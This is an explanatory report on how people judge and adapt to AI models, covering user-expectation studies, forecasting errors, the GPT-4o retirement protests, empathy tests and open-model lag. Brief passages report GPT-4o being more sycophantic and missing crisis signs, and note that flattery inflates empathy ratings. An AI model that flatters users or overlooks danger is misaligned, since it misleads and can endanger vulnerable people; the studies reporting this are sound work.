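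Policies that name models are even more fragile. Suppose a firm approved Gemini 2.5 Pro for drafting contracts and banned all Flash models because they had done badly in its tests. Since 1 December 2026, staff who request the approved model have received answers from a Flash model, though nobody has broken the rule as written. The firm could avoid this by requiring any model to pass a test before it drafts contracts, and by keeping the names of approved models in a separate dated list that someone checks against the providers' retirement pages. Its software should also record which model the provider reports using for each answer, so that the firm can find the affected contracts if a switch goes unnoticed.

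## What users know about the model they are using

An organisation can run a new model on its own test cases before relying on it, but someone who opens a chatbot for help with a tax form can judge it only by a few past answers, perhaps from an earlier model. They have to guess what else the chatbot can do.

### Guessing from a few answers

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make such guesses. The researchers asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them a model's answer to a different question, and asked them to revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks, 57 of them from the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

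Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that probably would. People reacted more to failures than to successes. For example, they may well think worse of a model's chemistry after it gets a basic question about colour wrong, but they probably won't think better of its chemistry after a correct answer.

These guesses can make a better model less reliable in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve hard calculus problems may give it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, it gets 200 out of 300 right, or 67%. The first model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, gets all 100 right.

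To find out whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict how people would revise their estimates. They then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. If b is the person's belief that the model will succeed, a question scores

b if the model is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong

where α is how much more a mistake matters than a correct answer. A user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure has an α of 99. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score, so that 1 would mean perfect foresight.

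| How sure the user must be | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give users false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

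The difference is small, though. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. A score of about 0.38 means people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and the figure for GPT-4 is only a point or two higher than for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The score also barely improves when a model makes fewer mistakes. If GPT-4 got 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, Alpaca got 600 wrong, and users trusted 60% of the wrong answers, they would accept 180 mistakes from GPT-4 and 360 from Alpaca. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people couldn't tell where GPT-4 would fail than that they would have been safer with a weaker model.

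The respondents didn't know which model they were judging, so they couldn't take its reputation into account. All eight models are now old, and repeating the test today would require harder questions because models now score near the maximum on MMLU.

### Later tests

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. They take failure at a task that is easy for people as strong evidence that an AI is bad in general, and success at a hard task as strong evidence that it is good, so they may reject a useful system because of one silly mistake. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), suggests that this habit is hard to break, because people kept expecting an AI that was good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Someone with this expectation would badly misjudge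 GPT-5.5, which did well on GestaltBench's animal photographs but failed on nearly all the animals drawn in text symbols.

A newer experiment complicates this account. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people generate diagrams with AI and inserted errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of the output. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Perhaps people count failures when they stay with one kind of task, and judge by how hard a task is for humans when they have to guess about a different kind.

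A model's reputation matters too. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. A page introducing the model either described it accurately or presented it as a better or worse model than it was. Participants then used the model to generate an image, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms.

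Before they started, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people with an undersold one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the oversold models were weaker on average. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually had, not on how it was described. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinions of it changed, but the quality of their work did not.

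The study lasted only one session, so the effect may fade with longer use. But the effect is a good reason to distrust first impressions of a new release, which users usually form while the developer is promoting it. Someone comparing two models could ask a colleague to hide the models' names.

### How OpenAI measures capability overhang

People who underestimate a model may never give it the work it could do. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) tried to measure this unused capability by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working through a problem. OpenAI assumed that harder questions need more of these tokens.

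Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay for the same plan, a heavy user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Even among paying business users who were active each month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never tried reasoning and 12% had never tried search.

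These figures compare users with each other, not with the limit of what the model can do, and OpenAI acknowledges that the measure is imperfect. A heavy user might have harder problems or more of them, while someone who writes short emails may need very little reasoning from the model. In OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), the overhang is the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. Token counts don't measure that value. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but their jobs may have suited those features better.

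Low use may also mean that the product is weak. If people pay for a tool and can't think of anything to do with it on an ordinary day, it may not solve a problem they have. Calling low use an overhang blames the customer. The figures on functions that people never tried aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because they don't show how many others tried a function once and gave up.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. By its account, seven times as much reasoning requires seven times as much computing power, which OpenAI sells. It also uses the report to promote its programmes for governments, including training, certificates and ChatGPT for schools. The figures may still be right, but an independent test would be better. A researcher could show a random half of a company's staff a function they don't use, then check months later whether they still used it and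 whether their work had improved. If most had stopped using it, the weak-product explanation would be more plausible.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Most people also underestimated how fast models would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expect in six months will take six to 18 months.

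| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
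| AI solves a mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two tests were higher than most people's but still too low, and he gives two reasons. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, though it looks trivial, and three more doublings bring it to 32%.

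Forecasters sometimes did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in one survey for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey was 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test.

On one question, superforecasters were less sceptical about AI than experts and the public. Their median forecast was that AI would beat top human forecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. These figures come from *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, which has an interest in superforecasters' reputation. Even 2028 may prove too late, because *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI had probably drawn level with skilled forecasters by July 2026.

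Forecasts about the economy held up better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. People therefore seem to have underestimated the models' abilities more than their economic effects, which makes sense if new abilities take a long time to put to use.

### A quiz with outdated answers

Surveys of public knowledge can also go wrong, because the answers they count as correct may become outdated. In July 2021, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) and the polling firm Echelon Insights gave 1,547 American adults a quiz of 20 statements about AI. Only 16% passed. The results came out that December, and GeekWire reported them under the headline *Survey suggests 84% of Americans are illiterate about AI*.

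In the quiz reported in *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, 79% of respondents thought AI could write basic software programs by itself, and 64% thought it could transcribe conversations as well as a person. Both answers were marked wrong. Some of the official answers were debatable even at the time. A researcher who had helped develop a system for reading chest X-rays wasn't sure how to answer the question about chest X-rays.

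AI2 was still using the results in January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT came out. In *America needs AI literacy now*, DeCario (2023) counted as a mistake the belief, held by 70% of respondents, that a single AI program could do many kinds of task, and called AI programs "savants" that could do only narrow ones. All three of these "mistakes" describe today's models well. Someone who made all three and got ten other answers right would have failed in 2021, when the pass mark was 12, but would pass with 13 if the three were marked correct.

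A low score on an old quiz is poor evidence about what people know now. Comparing scores from 2021 and 2026 would also be unfair without updating the answers, because someone who had learned the 2021 answers perfectly would now be wrong about programming. Questions about how the technology works should last longer. In the AI2 survey, 73% knew that AI learns from large amounts of data, which is still true. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults that concentrated on how these systems work. Questions about what AI can do need a date and preferably the name of a model.

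### Underestimating a model and trusting it too much

The same person can expect too little of a model and still believe its wrong answers. Suppose an accountant predicts which of 20 tasks a model can do. She expects it to succeed at 12, but it fails at three of them. She expects it to fail at the other eight, but it succeeds at five. She was wrong about eight of the 20 tasks, even though her total of 12 predicted successes is close enough to the actual 14 to suggest that she knows the model quite well. The three unexpected failures could put errors into her clients' accounts, and she is doing five tasks by hand that the model could do.

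Telling her that models are better than she thinks might help with the five tasks where she underestimates them, but make things worse on the three where she overestimates them. General warnings might do the opposite. She needs to know which tasks belong to each group.

Trusting AI too much can be dangerous. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident. But in a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, 70% said that AI made mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least some of the time.

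People may check less than they say. About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which won't catch a plausible mistake on an unfamiliar subject. This problem grows as models improve and their remaining mistakes get harder to spot. Others said they had stopped checking because the AI had usually been right. That may be sensible with one model, but after an update, part of that experience comes from a model they no longer use.

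### Notices, training and practice

Notices are easy to add, but there is little evidence that they improve people's judgement. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, people disliked vague reminders that AI can make mistakes and preferred concrete advice to check the results, and some also wanted to know how. The survey measured which wording people liked, not whether it made them check more or catch more errors. Some of the researchers work for Google, which has to write such notices itself.

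Showing people an example of what an update changed may work better than announcing the change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) had 280 people correct a simple AI agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. After each update, some participants watched the old and new versions side by side on the same grid as before. Others watched them on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, 72.7% of the second group correctly preferred the old version, compared with 42.0% of the first. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking users which demonstration they liked wouldn't have revealed the better one.

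A third group got only a notice and did worse overall than the people who saw the biggest difference. This isn't a fair test of notices, because the software installed every update for that group without letting them refuse. Showing users the biggest difference would be harder with a chatbot. The researchers could calculate the agent's score on every grid, but nobody has a complete list of what people ask ChatGPT. Model diffing could supply some examples, though someone would still have to decide which differences matter to a particular user.

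**Training** has the weakest evidence of the three. OpenAI proposes courses and certificates to reduce the overhang but reports no test of whether they work. It reports that more than 60% of Estonia's teachers use its education product every week, but this isn't evidence that they understand it. An evaluation of a course should measure both kinds of error in the accountant's example, because a course that only made people more enthusiastic could increase both use and misplaced trust.

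**Hands-on use** seems to correct some false beliefs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared beginners who had language models with beginners who had only the internet. The group with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Between the second and eighth weeks, their belief that the models were helping them fell, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. The users' doubts were reasonable, because the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and the group with models requested the correct materials about as often as the internet group did. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

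But knowledge gained this way also goes out of date. Someone who learned in 2025 that models were poor at laboratory work, and hasn't tried again, may now be underestimating them. A user could keep a short list of tasks, including some that the old model got wrong, and repeat them whenever the model changes. None of these studies tested this routine, and users can follow it only if the provider tells them when the model changes.

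## How users respond when a familiar model is replaced

When a developer replaces a model, some of what users have learned about its habits no longer applies. Many GPT-4o users felt they had lost much more than that, and they campaigned to get the old model back.

### Two removals in six months

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o, which had been the default for almost 15 months. GPT-4o disappeared from each account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, and old conversations with it reopened in GPT-5. Programmers kept their access to GPT-4o, but Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that for everyone else there was "no deprecation period at all". The dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

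| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, and users can choose among four new personalities |
| 12 August | GPT-4o returns for all paying users |
| 15 August | OpenAI makes GPT-5 warmer |
| 12 November | GPT-5.1 replaces GPT-5, which stays available to paying users for three months |
| 19 December | Users can adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
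| 13 February | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |

BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade* quotes Altman admitting, a day after GPT-5 launched, that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". VentureBeat reported that four days later he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. OpenAI later gave 15 days' notice of its removal. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune.

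OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for retiring GPT-4o: it had improved the newer models' personality, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o after August 2025, so if one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users that month, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people.

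### What the protesters wrote

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and found attachment to GPT-4o in 27% of posts and practical dependence on it in 13%; about 6% contained both. One user had built a persona called Rui on the model and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another, who relied on the model in a creative business, called its sudden loss "a huge blow".

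The 13% probably overstates how many people complained about disrupted work. Lai's category of practical dependence includes posts about feeling valued or understood, and the code for productivity and automation applied to only 55 posts (3.7%).

Lai also asked whether losing the choice of model made the protest stronger. A word search found 72 posts with phrases such as "no option" or "forced". Of these, 31% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. Language of grief or betrayal was about equally common in both groups (15% and 14%).

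Even the link with rights is uncertain. It comes almost entirely from 31 posts with the most forceful wording, and the search found only 12% of the posts that human readers put in the same category. The two word lists may also overlap. "Removed without consent" counted as a sign of lost choice and "consent" as rights language, so a single phrase could put a post in both groups.

A later study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers more of the campaign. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

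The campaign was also about how OpenAI behaved. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% in which they asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. These percentages are provisional, because Wu has so far checked how the AI sorted only 200 posts, and that check covered the reasons users gave, not their demands.

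The reaction also differed between languages. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, classified 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to a more relational sense of self in Japan, but it could also come from differences in who posts about AI on X in each language, and the sample is not enough to separate the two explanations. Naito's 38% for English is also well above the 27% Lai found for the same event, so the share depends a good deal on how researchers choose and classify posts.

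None of the three studies shows how many ChatGPT users felt this way. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, with 28% coming from the ten most active. People who liked GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, and people who moved to another company's chatbot may have stopped posting. The studies are better evidence of the kinds of loss people described than of how common each kind was.

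### Testing whether the newer models had lost their empathy

Many protesters said the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini (a small reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of GPT-5).

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts, eight about mental health and six about companionship. They covered situations such as a recent bereavement, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts, a lonely retiree who chats every day and a user who tries to start a romance with the AI. Each script had ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. The user first disclosed a problem, then pressed for advice, then showed signs of dependence, and finally raised a new worry before the conversation wound down. In a short instruction, the models were told that they were not therapists and should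 be warm, helpful and honest about their limitations.

Each model went through each script five times, which gave 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. An AI grader scored each reply, given the conversation so far, on six measures from 1 to 10. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the models were the same.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
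|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini hardly differed in empathy. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing that someone was in danger, but more inclined to give advice that, under the scoring rules, only professionals should give. These changes partly cancelled out, so a combined score that gave crisis detection the most weight showed no clear difference between the models.

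The averages also don't show what happened within conversations. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for crisis detection averaged 3.6 on the second and third messages, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini averaged at least 7.8 on every message. GPT-4o caught up once the danger became obvious, so its average for the whole conversation was 6.76, which looks mediocre rather than alarming. In the script about panic attacks, GPT-4o did better than GPT-5-mini, scoring 9.68 to 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice.

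Keeman and Keeman conclude that the protest was real but "misdiagnosed", because users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. The scores make a large fall in empathy unlikely, at least as this grader measures it. The newer model, GPT-5-mini, scored an average of 0.10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a rough 95% interval for the difference from −0.13 to +0.33. But there are several reasons to doubt that this result settles the users' complaint.

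The most serious problem is that the test may have compared the wrong models. People who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 were paying customers, and OpenAI said that most use had moved to GPT-5.2, not GPT-5-mini. The GPT-4o in the test may also have differed from the one they missed. Keeman and Keeman accessed the model through the API and identify it only as GPT-4o. If they used the alias of that name, they tested the August 2024 snapshot. OpenAI kept changing the ChatGPT version after that, and Wu points out that it never released a dated snapshot of the later version.

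All three models also had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences, so two replies that feel quite different to a user could easily get the same score. Michael Keeman founded the company that owns the grader, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. The 70 conversations per model repeated only 14 scripts, so the results may not hold for other emotional conversations.

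### What users had noticed

The protesters were right that the model's manner had changed. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer eight days after its release because users found it "too reserved and professional", and Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o in their tests. But users may have been wrong to call the change a loss of empathy. Keeman and Keeman cite a study by Welivita and Pu in which GPT-4's replies got empathy ratings about 31% higher than people's replies, apparently helped by flattery, emojis and generic reassurance. Someone used to that style could reasonably call a more reserved model less empathetic, even if its replies showed just as much understanding.

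Keeman and Keeman's explanation is that people remember a model's best moments, and that GPT-4o produced more of these because it was less predictable. Their data only weakly support this. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (a standard deviation of 0.73 compared with 0.63), and o4-mini's varied more than either. GPT-4o was much less predictable at detecting crises, but its average score of 8.41 out of 10 left little room for higher scores, so most of that variation must have come from bad replies.

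A blind test would be more informative. Researchers could show users 20 unlabeled pairs of replies to their own past messages, with one reply from each model, and ask which came from GPT-4o. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Researchers could also ask which reply each person preferred, since telling two models apart doesn't show which is better. Hiding the names is important because a model's description affects how people rate it, as Morabito and colleagues found.

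Even a perfect blind test would miss part of what people said they had lost. The test scripts included no shared history, but some users had talked to GPT-4o for months and given it a name. One wrote publicly that using a new model was "like meeting a new person". A replacement with identical empathy scores could still feel like a stranger. The scores also can't show whether a particular relationship was good for the user. GPT-4o might, for example, have comforted one user through a bad year and missed warning signs in another.

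### Is this a gap in understanding?

A person can know what a new model does better and still prefer the old one. Willison quotes a Reddit user who accepted that GPT-5 was designed to be stronger at reasoning and programming but relied on GPT-4o for creative work and "emotional nuance". Higher scores in mathematics do not address that complaint. Much of the dispute seems to have been about what people value, so a better explanation of GPT-5's abilities would not have resolved it.

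OpenAI showed the clearest failure of understanding. Altman's admission suggests the company did not know how much GPT-4o's manner mattered to its users. Ordinary evaluation was unlikely to reveal this, and Willison, who regularly tests new models, wrote that he wouldn't know how to test emotional nuance.

But users lacked some important information. Someone in a crisis will find it hard to notice that a model has missed the crisis, and a user whose conversations always went well would have seen no sign of the problem. Shortly before launching GPT-5, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A user might still choose GPT-4o after learning this, but the choice would be better informed.

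### Making a replacement less abrupt

Longer notice is easy to give and clearly useful to people who work with a model, since they can save their prompts and try the replacement before they need it. OpenAI now gives longer notice in some cases. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3 in 2026, although programmers usually get longer. It is less clear that notice reduces distress. In Wu's data, posting peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced in advance, rather than in August, when it had given no warning. But the comparison isn't fair, because by February the campaign had had six months to organise.

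Continued access does more for people who are attached to a model, provided that they get the same model. OpenAI kept GPT-4o for paying users for six months after restoring it. From late September, however, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. People who had kept GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it during those conversations. Moving to the API didn't fully solve the problem either, because OpenAI removed the alias for ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o on 17 February 2026, which left only older snapshots.

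OpenAI gave business, enterprise and education customers until 3 April to use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots, seven weeks longer than ordinary subscribers had, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The strongest argument against keeping an old model indefinitely is safety. If GPT-4o does miss crises more often, the people most attached to it may also be most at risk.

Selectable personalities could give users a familiar style with better crisis detection. But OpenAI introduced the first four, including a "warm and laid-back" one called Listener, the day it removed GPT-4o, and they did not prevent the protest. The later controls are finer, but none of these studies tested whether they make a new model feel like GPT-4o. A warmer setting won't restore Rui for someone who believes he existed only in GPT-4o. It might also weaken the safety improvements. OpenAI reported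 that its warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic in its own tests, but Keeman and Keeman tested only one neutral instruction, not a warmer one.

Plain descriptions of changes would help users tell a real change from an imagined one. OpenAI's note of 15 August 2025 was fairly good because it gave examples of what "warmer" meant, such as saying "Good question". In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 Instant would be "more measured and grounded in tone", which is much harder to picture. Showing users both versions' replies to the same message would be better, and Solomon and colleagues' experiment suggests choosing messages where the replies differ most.

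Descriptions also need to be prompt. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned on ChatGPT's "Extended" setting. It explained this in its release notes on 4 February, after fixing the problem. For 25 days, users who suspected that the model was reasoning less were right but could not confirm it.

An overlap with a fixed end date, which Naito also recommends, is probably the most promising arrangement because it lets people compare the two models in their own conversations before they lose one. OpenAI did roughly this when it released GPT-5.1, keeping GPT-5 for three months so that paying users could switch at their own pace. But frequent releases limit how much an overlap can help. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, so a subscriber who took the full three months to switch to it would have had to switch again less than four weeks later.

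## What rival developers and outside researchers can see

A company can be only a few months behind OpenAI or Anthropic and still know very little about how they build their models. It can pay for a new model and test it on the day it is released, but it can't test the next one before its release. Outside researchers face the same limits and usually have less money.

### How far open models trail

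Most estimates of the lag compare closed models, which run only on computers the developer controls or approves, with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The usual method is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that did at least as well on the same tests, and count the months between their releases.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months.

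Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more estimates, and The Decoder reports one from Lyptus Research, based on 291 hacking tasks.

| What the test measured | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking tasks (Lyptus Research) | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | 2026 | 4 months |
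| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | 2026 | 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models probably lag further behind closed ones on long tasks, because small weaknesses add up over many steps, as they do in a chain of model calls. The lag also grows when closed models suddenly advance in one field, by a month every month until an open model catches up. AISI saw such an advance in hacking in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

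It is hard to tell whether open models are catching up. AISI's earlier internal tests put the lag in hacking at six to ten months, so by that measure it has shrunk. On general capability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a lag one month longer than Epoch AI had found seven months earlier. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in a single model's score, which is equivalent to nearly three months of progress.

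The gap can also look quite different when measured in points. In May 2026, open models were four months behind but eight points lower on the ECI. Epoch AI compares that eight-point difference to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took about eight months to achieve. Both figures can be right because the best score rises in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 until January, when a new one scores 158, and an open model scores 151 in April. The open model is three months behind, because the first closed model to reach 151 came out in January, but it is seven points below the best closed model.

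Closed rivals are often much closer than this. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google's newest model ranked third in November, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Three weeks earlier, another Google model had ranked first.

All these estimates start from the date a closed model became known to outsiders. If a leading developer uses a model internally for two months before announcing it, an open model with a measured lag of four months is six months behind the best model in existence.

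### Are only OpenAI and Anthropic releasing faster?

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick suggested that if AI was helping to build better AI, the companies that benefited should release products and models more and more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim by counting major releases since 2023. Over the latest four quarters, Anthropic made six, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. SwiftAlerts concluded that only Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating.

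The claim was weak even then. SwiftAlerts' own chart showed Google speeding up sharply in the second quarter of 2026, which the analysis called a catch-up. The count of zero for Meta left out Muse Spark, which was released that April. By 18 November the claim was out of date, because Google had released four models in seven weeks.

Counting those four models overstates Google's progress, though, because they include different tiers of one generation, and Neon scored only one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index. Counting only new generations would make Google look much slower. Release counts are therefore poor evidence for or against self-improving AI. SwiftAlerts admits that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could produce the same pattern.

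### Models that few outsiders can use

Some of the most capable models reach the public late or not at all. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October, the day the model took first place on Artificial Analysis' index.

Restricted access doesn't always keep outsiders behind for long. Three weeks after Carbon, Google released Neon, which scored slightly higher on the index and cost about 17% less per task. Artificial Analysis had also tested Carbon, so the public knew roughly how good it was. However, the abilities that matter most for safety can stay restricted. Google made Neon generally available but offered its cyber version through a more restricted route, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3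 overall at its xhigh level* (2026).

Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview that described the model's capabilities at length but said much less about what produced them. The card showed that capability had risen faster than Anthropic's earlier trend. Anthropic credited human research rather than help from AI, but wouldn't describe the advance because the details were "research-sensitive".

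Anthropic also reported that technical staff, in an informal survey, estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows how hard it was for outsiders to use this number. Taken literally, it means the AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood thought a gain that large very unlikely, and had to ask how far Anthropic itself believed the figure.

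For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models.

Some of the 18-point fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies had stayed at 58 and three new ones had scored 20, the average would have dropped to 49 even though no company had disclosed less. Scores also varied widely, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The index is better evidence that most developers disclose little than that they disclose less than they used to.

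### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest look outsiders have had at a leading developer's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

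The data also covered the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR had limited access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

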